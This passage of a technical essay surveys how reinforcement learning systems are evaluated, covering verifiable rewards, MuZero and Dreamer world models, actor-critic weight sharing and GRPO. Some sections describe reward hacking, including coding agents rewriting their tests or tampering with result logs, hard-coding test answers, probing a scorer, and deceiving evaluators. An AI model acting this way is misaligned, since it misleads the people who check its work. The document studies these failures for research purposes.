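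Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which a program can check, while DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a trained verifier to judge proofs in ordinary language. Whether a program can check a task therefore depends partly on whether someone has found a formal way to state it. Engineers keep finding ways to do this. He and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for predicting the next words of ordinary text, and one that turns web questions about law and social science into multiple-choice questions. However, answering a multiple-choice question about a contract takes a much narrower skill than advising a client well.

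Long tasks are hard to train on even when a reliable test exists. Each of R1-Zero's updates used 512 scored answers, which is practical when a check takes seconds. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 improved only modestly on those tasks. Research projects can take months, and often nobody knows the right result beforehand. He and colleagues expect reliable answers to become scarcer as models match or surpass human experts.

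For writing, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and its researchers called large-scale training on such tasks an open problem. Fixed rules weren't enough even for some reasoning problems, so the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare answers with a reference when they collected examples for fine-tuning. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since returned to AI judges with rubrics for open-ended tasks. Hubert and colleagues point out a similar limit within mathematics. Lean can confirm a proof, but building new theories also requires a sense of which ideas are interesting, and they say how to teach this to a machine is an open question.

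### A checker that the policy can influence

A policy may be able to influence a test suite that is outside its network. R1 passed the reach test easily because it had no tools and could only submit text for a separate program to mark. An agent that repairs software on a real computer may be able to edit its tests, like the invented coding agent, or alter the log of results. Wang and colleagues list rewritten tests and tampered rewards among the known kinds of reward hacking by coding agents and other tool-using systems. They also review evidence that learning such shortcuts can lead a model to deceive its evaluators in other tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents in one evaluation seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

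A policy can also exploit weak tests without altering them. If it has access to leap-year tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, it can write a program that stores those three answers. In *Absolute Zero*, the model gets only half of the examples to reconstruct a program from, and the checker also uses the other half. Python also runs each newly proposed program twice to check that it always gives the same output, but a program that returns one value 90% of the time and another 10% would pass this check 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

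Running a model's programs also creates a risk of tampering, so Zhao and colleagues reject proposed programs that use certain packages capable of harming the Python environment. Such a filter blocks only the kinds of tampering that someone has thought of. AlphaProof has fewer ways to tamper because it can only propose proof steps as text. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets people leave part of a proof unfinished, but AlphaProof's environment rejects any step that uses it, and the kernel checks the finished proof again. That protection would be much weaker if AlphaProof could also edit files on the machine that runs the kernel.

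## World-model agents: MuZero and Dreamer

An agent that compares several actions before choosing one needs scores for events that haven't happened. Lean and test suites can't provide these, because Lean checks only proof steps that AlphaProof has already proposed, and a test suite scores only existing programs. If the agent has the rules of the game, it can calculate the outcomes, as AlphaZero does. Otherwise it needs a world model, a learned predictor of what happens next.

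Some agents use a world model to plan, predicting the results of possible actions just before they act. Others use it to generate imagined sequences of events, then train the policy on them as if they were real. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trace this second use back to Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990. A game can't award points for imagined events, so most of these agents also contain a learned model that predicts the reward.

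### One training step of MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero doesn't get the rules of the game, apart from a list of the legal moves in the current position. It learns three functions instead:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

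The representation function $h$ turns past observations $o$ into a hidden state $s^0$, a list of numbers that stands for the current situation. Given a hidden state and an action, the dynamics function $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a policy $p$ and a value estimate $v$.

A training step starts from a recorded stretch of play. MuZero encodes the observations up to some moment and then applies $g$ five times, using the actions that the agent really took. It doesn't look at the later observations, so it has to predict five steps ahead from the first hidden state. Training then adjusts all three functions together to reduce

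$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $K = 5$, the three losses $l$ measure errors in the predicted reward, value and policy, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The target for the reward is $u$, the points that the game actually gave. In Atari video games, the target for the value is the points from the next ten steps plus an estimate of what follows:

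$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

The estimate $\nu$ and the policy target $\pi$ both come from the search that MuZero ran when it chose its move. In Atari, each search runs 50 simulations. Each simulation follows a path of promising actions, adds one new predicted state, and passes that state's value and the predicted rewards back along the path. If 30 of the 50 simulations begin with a step left, 15 with a jump and 5 with a step right, the policy target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

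The policy therefore learns from the game's points only indirectly, by imitating a search that adds up predicted rewards and values. If $g$ predicts too many points for stepping left, the search explores that step more often and the policy learns to prefer it. But when the agent steps left in the real game, the points it actually receives become a training target for $g$.

MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, treats reward differently from policy and value. It reruns the search on recorded games with the latest network to produce new targets for the policy and the value. The recorded rewards stay the same because they don't depend on the network.

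Gradients, which determine how each weight changes, flow unblocked from the reward error back to the hidden state, though MuZero halves them at each application of $g$ to keep the updates in proportion. The hidden state is trained entirely through predicting reward, value and policy, so it doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen. If the colour of the sky never affects the score or the best move, nothing in training pushes MuZero to represent it.

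For Go, chess and shogi, Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward loss, since the only reward comes at the end of the game, and trained the value estimate to predict the final result. MuZero's search uses this estimate even at the end of a game, where AlphaZero's search used the true result.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. It scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753. An agent that builds its representation from reward has little signal to learn from when points are rare, although R2D2, which had no world model, scored 2,061.

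### One training step of DreamerV3

Dreamer agents use their world model for practice. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents the third version, DreamerV3. DreamerV3 has three networks: a world model, a critic, and an actor, which is the policy. All three train while the agent keeps playing.

The world model trains first in each step, on recorded play. An encoder turns each frame into a compact representation, and a sequence model keeps a running summary of what has happened. From these, smaller networks predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the frame. The world model also has to guess the next representation before it sees the next frame. If $p$ is this guess and $q$ is what the encoder produces after seeing the frame, two further losses bring them together:

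$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p))\big)$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training treats the quantity inside it as fixed. The first loss therefore changes only the guess, and the second changes only the encoder. The second has a tenth of the weight of the first, so the encoder mostly describes the frame and adapts only slightly to what is easy to predict. Both losses switch off when the two distributions are already close. Without this cutoff, the encoder could make the future perfectly predictable by recording nothing about it.

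Next comes the practice. Starting from a recorded situation, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state and its reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. The return at each step combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big], \qquad R_T = v_T$$

Here $c_t$ is 0 if the model predicts that the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the return relies on later steps rather than on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1 followed by a critic's estimate of 5 give a return of 6. If the reward predictor wrongly predicts a reward of 3 for the third state, the return is 8.

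The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor minimises

$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t - v_t}{\max(1,S)}\right)\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

together with a bonus for varying its actions. $S$ is the typical range of returns. Actions that did better than the critic expected become more likely. The stop-gradient matters a good deal for the separation of reward and policy. Without it, an update meant to improve the actor could also look for ways to change the return itself, for example through the reward predictor. With it, the score enters the actor's update as a plain number. The reward predictor learns only from rewards that the environment really gave.

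The critic also trains on recorded sequences with their true rewards, weighted 0.3 times as much as imagined sequences. This helps in tasks where rewards are hard to predict.

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings throughout. It also learned to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples. Finding a diamond requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items, which starts with wood and includes an iron pickaxe, and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

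### How much of the representation comes from evaluation

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the same work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested which training signals the representation depends on. They trained two versions of the agent on 14 tasks, one in which errors in predicting reward and value could no longer change the representation, and one in which errors in reconstructing the frame could no longer change it. The first still had a reward predictor and a critic, but these had to use whatever representation the other losses produced.

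DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so it gets most of its concepts from learning what the world looks like and how it changes, and comparatively few from learning what is rewarding. MuZero is at the other extreme because it doesn't reconstruct anything. DreamerV3 beat MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation, but the two agents differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that reconstruction is better. *MuDreamer* (2024) proposes a design based on DreamerV3 that doesn't use reconstruction. Still, an agent can evidently be strong whether evaluation shapes almost all of its representation or rather little of it.

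This weakens one possible version of the functional-necessity reading, in which evaluation has to involve everything a capable learner knows. It doesn't weaken the claim that an evaluator needs the learner's concepts. DreamerV3's reward predictor relies on a representation that the agent built, much as Byrnes's thought assessors do.

### Exploiting errors in the copy

A policy trained on a learned estimate of the reward can learn to exploit the estimate's errors. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model bias and model exploitation, describes it as a limitation of the Dreamer approach, and adds that errors can build up over an imagined sequence.

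Suppose an agent of this kind learns the diamond game but has never pushed a diamond into the wall beside the goal area. Its world model might wrongly predict that the diamond slides along the wall into the goal, and the reward predictor would correctly give a point for that predicted state. Or the world model might correctly predict that the diamond stays put, while the reward predictor wrongly gives a point because the diamond is close to the goal. Either error would train the policy to push diamonds into the wall.

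An ordinary reward model for a chatbot has only the second problem, since the answers it scores are real text. Timor and colleagues separate the two sources of error in a bound. Let $J(\pi,\mathcal{M})$ be the total discounted reward of a policy in the real environment and $J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal{M}})$ its total in the learned one. If the reward predictor is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$, and the predicted next state never by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$, then

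$$\big|J(\pi,\mathcal{M}) - J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal{M}})\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

The constants $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ limit how sharply the reward, the policy and the next state can change with their inputs. The first term adds up the same reward error at every step, discounted by $\gamma$, since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is usually larger because a wrong state leads to a wrong action and then to another wrong state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = 1$ and $L_\pi = L_f = 0.5$, an error of 0.01 in every reward can shift the total by at most 0.1, while an error of 0.01 in every next state can shift it by about 0.42.

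The bound held in all 525 cases that Timor and colleagues tested, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap. The bound also requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ to be less than 1, which roughly means that small errors in the state fade over time. The more serious problem for exploitation is that $\varepsilon$ is the largest error anywhere, including in situations nobody has recorded. The policy can end up exploiting that error, just as it can exploit errors in a frozen reward model.

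Random noise in the rewards is harmless on average if it averages to zero, because the policy's updates still point in the right direction on average, and imagining more sequences reduces the remaining scatter. A bias that favours some behaviour over others doesn't average out, however many sequences the agent imagines. A trained reward predictor makes the same error each time it is given the same imagined state, so most of its errors probably behave like bias. The proxy rewards for Gao and colleagues' language models had the same problem.

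In MuZero and DreamerV3, new experience corrects such errors. When the agent pushes a diamond into the wall, it gets no reward, and the recorded experience trains both the dynamics and the reward predictor. The correction is quick because the policy seeks out the situations that the model overestimates. If the model underestimates a good action, the agent may never try it, and the error can last. Dreamer's bonus for varied actions makes this less likely.

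Hafner and colleagues found a mild form of the problem at the start of training. A reward predictor with random weights sometimes predicted large rewards, which delayed learning until experience corrected it. They solved this by initializing the predictor's last layer to zero, so that every predicted reward starts at 0.

MuZero gives some indication of what happens when an agent relies more heavily on its model than it did in training. At Go, its play kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, though it had trained with about 0.1 seconds. On Atari, it improved only up to about 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model of those games was less accurate. Much longer searches made its play only slightly worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, true quality could fall a long way. The difference may be that MuZero had been correcting its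 model on its own play throughout training.

### Dreamer 4 and training without fresh experience

A half-trained robot can break things, so engineers would like to train it entirely from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, attempted this in *Minecraft* with Dreamer 4. They used 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and the agent never touched the game during training. The work has three phases:

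1. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters learns to predict the video from the players' actions.
2. The researchers add a policy head and a reward head, which are small networks that read the transformer's output. The policy head learns to imitate the players, and the reward head learns to predict when a player completes one of 20 tasks, such as obtaining an item. The transformer continues to train along with them.
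3. The policy practises in imagination. The transformer and the reward head stay frozen, and only the policy head and a new value head change.

The task instruction can influence the heads but not the predicted video, because otherwise the model might learn that asking for a diamond makes one appear.

The third phase looks much like the training of InstructGPT, including a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting point. The penalty is useful here because no new experience will correct the model, so the policy has to stay near situations that the recordings cover, where the model is more likely to be right.

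Two other design choices also protect against imagined success. Half of the training sequences are an even sample of the recordings, and the other half show players completing a task. Hafner and colleagues trained the video prediction only on the even sample, because the successful sequences would have made it too optimistic. The policy learns only from whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. They chose this method to balance tasks with different scales of reward, but it should also limit the effect of a single greatly inflated prediction.

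The agent then played 1,000 hour-long games in the real *Minecraft*. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that only imitated the players, starting from Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better after practicing in imagination than after its own imitation stage, with larger gains for the harder items. These gains appeared in the real game, so they can't be an artifact of the world model, and the reward head must have been right often enough to be useful.

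Dreamer 4 still finds diamonds in only 0.7% of games. All the DreamerV3 agents trained on *Minecraft* found diamonds, but they learned from their own play and had simplified crafting commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from recordings. Dreamer 4's world model also has errors that a policy could exploit. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes blur or turn into other items, which could produce a reward for something the player never made. Hafner and colleagues suggest several next steps, including adding a small amount of corrective experience from the real game.

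*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) criticises Dreamer for following a single imagined future from each starting point, and explores several possible states instead. In a simulated game of tag, this raised the score by 4.5% and reduced its variance by 28%. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies inside a world model, with a separate success classifier for each task. The classifiers learn from labels provided by demonstrations and stay frozen while the policy adapts. The paper doesn't train a reward model for a second world model, because that world model wasn't accurate enough for a policy to optimise against.

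### The agents on the five tests

The game's own score passes all five tests, as the counting program in the diamond game does. The learned copies do less well:

| Evaluator | Source | Shared weights | Shared origin | Coupled updating | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero's predicted reward, Atari | partly | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| DreamerV3's predicted reward | pass | partly | pass | **fail** | pass |
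| Dreamer 4's predicted reward, during practice | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass | pass |

MuZero gets "partly" for source because its reward prediction is trained on the game's points but depends on a hidden state that policy training also changes. DreamerV3's actor has its own weights and can't alter the reward predictor, though both use the same representation as input. Its networks start from random weights, so they share no pretrained model. Dreamer 4's policy and reward heads share one pretrained transformer, but the reward head stays fixed while the policy is trained by reinforcement learning.

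The source of the agent's experience explains the results on coupled updating. An agent that keeps playing can keep correcting its evaluator, because the game supplies the labels. Hafner and colleagues could freeze Dreamer 4's evaluator because they had no new experience to give it. They mention that training the whole transformer during practice works slightly better, but then the reward head has to keep training on the recordings too, or it stops working properly. Because the evaluator shared weights with the policy, the policy's updates changed it, and the engineers needed extra training to undo the effect.

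These failures give little support to either reading of the brain. The agents need a copy of the reward only to score imagined events, and MuZero, which had no simulator, played about as well as AlphaZero, which had a perfect one. The game still determines what counts as success for each of these agents.

### When the world gives no points

Many virtual worlds, like the physical world, give no signal when someone completes a task. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that follows instructions in 3D games. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a first attempt at self-improvement, in which Gemini, Google's language model, proposes tasks that look achievable and scores the agent's attempts. The agent then trains on those scored attempts. Practising in the actual game worlds keeps it from exploiting errors in a world model's physics, but it can still exploit errors in Gemini's scoring.

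In *Absolute Zero*, a model also generated its own tasks, but Python checked the solutions. The SIMA 2 report says the training raises the agent's scores and improves its capabilities. Higher scores from Gemini alone would be weak evidence of improved capabilities, because the training selects for those scores.

A language model can also serve as the world model. WebDreamer is a planner for agents that use a computer, and *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reruns it with one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, in every role. The model proposes three actions, predicts the consequences of each one three times, and rates each predicted sequence ten times. A rating is 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent carries out the action with the highest average rating.

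Here nothing outside the model checks the plan before the agent acts. If the model wrongly predicts that pressing a button will save a file, it can propose pressing the button and rate the predicted result as a success. Because the weights don't change, a mistaken rating affects only one decision, whereas in Dreamer it would also train the policy. As the paper's title indicates, agents that already had a tutorial for the task gained little from the world model.

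### A hard-wired cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent with a world model and a fixed basic evaluator. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the agent's cost module, which outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort. The agent tries to keep this number low over the long run. An intrinsic cost, which training cannot change, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in rule. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost.

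This design resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain, with a fixed steering subsystem and learned predictions of its signals. Unlike in Dreamer, the agent carries the original evaluator as well as a learned copy. The intrinsic cost is fixed, so training could neither corrupt nor correct it.

In his reply, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind AI, as LeCun hopes, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost module. A designer can wire a damage sensor into the module in advance, but it is much less clear what to wire in for kindness. If the module has to score imagined futures, the designer also has to connect a fixed circuit to concepts that the learner hasn't formed yet, which is the same problem that arises for the genome.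 DreamerV3 avoids this difficulty by training its reward predictor on examples, but this requires an environment that already gives the right rewards.

Researchers have built parts of LeCun's proposal, mainly the world model. LeCun argued for predicting in a learned representation instead of predicting every pixel. Timor and colleagues, who include LeCun, discuss several systems that do this, along with a 2026 method for making imagined sequences follow straighter paths. Their own analysis assumes a learned reward model whose errors shrink with more examples, so it doesn't test whether an unchangeable cost would work.

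## Policy and value networks: experiments on sharing and separating weights

MuZero trains its policy and value estimate with one joint loss, but its results can't show whether separate networks would have done better or worse. To find out, researchers have to run the same algorithm with shared and with separate networks. Several groups have done this, and their studies are the closest thing to controlled experiments on mixing evaluation with behaviour. These studies concern the value estimate, not the reward, which came from the game or simulator in either arrangement.

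### Shared features and conflicting gradients

Actor-critic methods are algorithms that have both a policy (the actor) and a critic. If the critic predicts 5 points from some situation and the agent gets 7 after its next action, that action has an advantage of 2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

In a shared design, one stack of layers turns the observation, such as a game's screen, into features. Two small output layers, or heads, then read the same features, one for the policy and one for the critic. Training lowers a combined loss:

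$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\,L_{\text{value}}$$

Sharing weights can help because the policy's training signal is noisy, while the critic's errors give the network something to learn from at almost every step. If the critic learns to recognise enemies because they lower the expected score, the policy can use that feature too.

But the two losses can push a shared weight in opposite directions. Suppose the policy's gradient would raise the weight by 0.2 and the critic's would lower it by 0.6. If the critic's loss is multiplied by $c = 0.5$, the weight falls by 0.1, which makes the policy slightly worse. A smaller $c$ reduces the harm to the policy but slows the critic's learning. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the choice as this kind of trade-off.

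### Experiments from 2020 and 2021

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained over 250,000 agents to control five simulated bodies. They varied more than 50 design choices, testing related ones in random combinations. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best result to expect from 20 random tries. Separate policy and value networks appeared to do better than shared ones on four of the five bodies. On one of those four, the best agents had 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy network and 256 in the value network.

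These agents received short lists of measurements. In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels, in which the agent sees only the screen. The standard algorithm, PPO, learned much less with two separate networks than with a shared one. They suspect that sharing matters more when the input is an image, because the policy then has to learn what to look for.

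Their compromise, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), alternates between two phases. During the policy phase, the policy and the critic train as separate networks. After 32 rounds of this, an auxiliary phase trains an extra value head on the policy network, using the saved data, to reduce

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_{\theta_\pi}(s) - \hat{V}\big)^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

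averaged over that data. Here $V_{\theta_\pi}$ is the extra head's estimate, $\hat{V}$ is the value target recorded earlier, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before the phase began. The first term gives the policy network features that are useful for predicting value, and the second stops its behaviour from changing much in the process. The extra head has no other use.

PPG learned in fewer steps than PPO in nearly every game. Running the auxiliary phase too often made it worse, presumably because each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy a little. Cobbe and colleagues also tried PPG with a single network, blocking the critic's gradient from the shared layers except during the auxiliary phase. This version did almost as well, so when the critic influenced the features seems to have mattered more than whether the policy and critic had separate weights.

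Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that features learned for predicting value can also mislead a policy. They compared two levels of the Procgen game *Ninja* whose opening scenes are essentially the same except for the background. The best action in both scenes is to move right, but a standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With, say, a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.99, the starting values would be about 7.9 and 6.1. Since little else distinguishes the scenes, the critic learns to use the background colour to predict these values. In a shared network, the policy may come to depend on the colour as well, and then fail on new levels.

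DAAC uses separate policy and value networks, and trains the policy network to predict advantages as well as choose actions. Predicting advantages replaces the learning signal that the policy network would otherwise get from the critic. Advantages depend less than values do on how much of the level is left. A second version, IDAAC, also penalises features that reveal which of two frames came first. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game. In the table, PPO with a shared network scores 100.

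| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better than Raileanu and Fergus's methods on the training levels, although they say their methods did best on both training and new levels. The results still fit their explanation, since PPG puts value information into the policy network and gained less on new levels. A test on four games supports their explanation more directly. DAAC did worse on new levels when its policy network predicted values instead of advantages, even though the critic was still separate.

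### Newer tests

All three studies are at least five years old. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) returned to Procgen in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* and measured what the networks had learned to represent. The table shows how the information in PPO's features changed when the policy and value function had separate networks instead of a shared one.

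| Information in the features | Policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one frame to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The policy and value networks evidently need different features. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to detect whether the part in front of it is defective, but to predict its future reward, it also needs the number of parts left.

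Separate networks did better than a shared one with four times as many parameters. This contradicts the result of Cobbe and colleagues, who also tested PPO on Procgen. Differences in tuning might explain the conflict, since Andrychowicz and colleagues found that details papers rarely mention, such as the policy's initial weights, can strongly affect performance. Garcin and colleagues did confirm that PPG's auxiliary phase helps, but only when it uses large and varied batches. With few examples, the policy network mostly picks up value information specific to particular levels.

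Surprisingly, the policy's features contained 37% more information about value after separation. The critic no longer shared weights with the policy, but it still helped to calculate the advantages. According to Garcin and colleagues, this steered the agent towards situations that revealed more about value. A policy with separate weights therefore still depends on its critic, just as what a chatbot learns still depends on a separate reward model.

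In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025), Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues tested transformers on simulated robots. When both the policy and the critic could update a shared transformer, the gradients kept growing and performance collapsed. When only the policy could update it, the agent did about as well as one with two transformers. They ran each version only three times, so a small difference in performance would be harder to detect than the collapse.

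Engineers still use both arrangements. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation agent for industrial sites that relies on sound and depth, shares its compute-heavy perception layers between the policy and the critic but stops the critic's gradient from updating them. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC's separate networks because its agent has to handle new tasks.

### GRPO and the missing critic

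With language models, a separate critic can be another network as large as the policy. InstructGPT had one, but many later systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek that has no critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt and compares the reward $r_i$ for each one with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

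Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting it gives 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The standard deviation is 0.43, and dividing by it gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

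GRPO replaces the critic with the average score of several answers the model has just generated for the same prompt. This average estimates the expected reward on that prompt without a value network, so there are no critic weights to share. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which shows that a model can learn advanced reasoning without a learned value estimate. This works partly because a language model can attempt the same prompt many times from exactly the same starting point, which a robot in the physical world usually can't do.

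GRPO's weakness is that it gives the whole answer a single score. If a long proof goes wrong only in its last line, training also discourages the good reasoning before it.

### Critics inside the policy

Researchers have been bringing critics back to solve this problem. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) lists several such methods from 2025 and 2026, including VAPO, GenAC and POISE. Their critics mainly provide a baseline, and the advantage still depends on the reward for the finished answer. The advantage is commonly $R - V(s)$, where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate for the answer so far.

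Their own method, AC2, often doesn't wait for a finished answer. It takes part of an earlier attempt at a proof and has the policy continue it in 16 different ways, for up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic then estimates how likely each continuation is to succeed, and the advantage is

$$A_i = V(s \cdot a_i) - \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g} V(s \cdot a_j)$$

where $s$ is the partial proof, $a_i$ is continuation $i$ and $g = 16$. The critic has the same weights as the policy. A prompt asks the model for a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and includes a correct solution if the model has found one before.

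In such an update, the network's own prediction replaces the reward. AC2 therefore uses the critic's prediction for a problem only after the policy has solved that problem at least once and the critic's recent predictions for it have been close to the actual rewards. The policy still finishes its answers on a quarter of these problems so that the researchers can keep checking the critic.

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems, with a separate language model as the judge. On 60 test problems, AC2 reached a peak score of 20.57%, against 18.50% for GRPO. AC2 passed GRPO's peak with 2.5 times less computation for generating answers. The peaks differ by only about 0.15 of a point per problem on the judge's seven-point scale, so the saving in computation is the more impressive result.

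AC2 scored better with restrictions on its critic. In a simplified version, Wen and colleagues removed the check on individual problems and trusted the critic everywhere once its average error was low. The score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% over ten steps, while the same version with the check reached 15.33%. Continuations of 2,000 tokens worked at first, but the score later fell from 16.62% to 13.57%. The researchers didn't compare their shared critic with a separate one, so the gains over GRPO show that a critic can help, but not that it has to share the policy's weights.

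In a more extreme design, He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, compute value estimates directly from the policy's next-token probabilities, without a value head or a special prompt. In the simplest form, the value of token $a$ after text $s$ would be $\rho \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\rho$ is a constant. They report that this form is unstable and its estimates can diverge, because each update to the policy also changes its learning target.

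Their method, ROVER, measures the change from the policy that wrote the current batch of answers:

$$Q(s,a) = \rho\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big]$$

All the estimates therefore start each round at 0. If $\rho = 1$ and training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the token's estimated value becomes about 0.41. DPO's implied reward has the same form, with the reference model in place of $\pi_{\text{old}}$. But ROVER's estimates are fitted to a target that includes the result of a program's check on each answer, so the policy can't raise its reward just by becoming more confident.

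An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ROVER averaged 48.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 39.7% for GRPO and 38.2% for PPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ROVER's lead over GRPO was only 1.2 points. These gains can't be credited to sharing weights alone, because ROVER also changes what the value means. Its estimates are supposed to reflect the chance of success if the model chose all its later tokens at random, whereas an ordinary critic estimates the chance of success if the model keeps following its current policy.

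### When sharing helped

Cobbe and colleagues got poor results from plain separation, which is the best evidence that a policy needs to share weights with its critic. But Garcin and colleagues found the opposite on the same games, and DAAC learned well once its policy network had advantages to predict. A policy that learns visual features from scratch may need a richer training signal than rewards provide, but that signal doesn't have to come from shared value features. A pretrained language model already has useful features, which may be one reason GRPO works without a critic.

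The clearest reason to share weights between the policy and value networks was to save computation, as with the perception layers in *ADAPT*. Sharing did harm when the critic's gradient could change the shared layers freely, and when the agent had trained on too few levels to distinguish useful features from accidental ones. Blocking the critic's gradient from the shared layers for most or all of training often avoided instability and still saved computation.

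## What the cases share, and whether they show that the brain had to be built this way

The table below compares evaluators whose scores trained a policy. It leaves out critics, which only predict reward, and DPO, which trains on people's comparisons directly. For MuZero and the Dreamer agents, it describes the learned copy of the reward, not the game's own score. It also includes one system not discussed earlier. In *URPO* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues trained a single language model both to answer prompts and to rank its own answers.

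| Year | System and evaluator | Source | Shared weights | Shared origin | Coupled updating | Reach |
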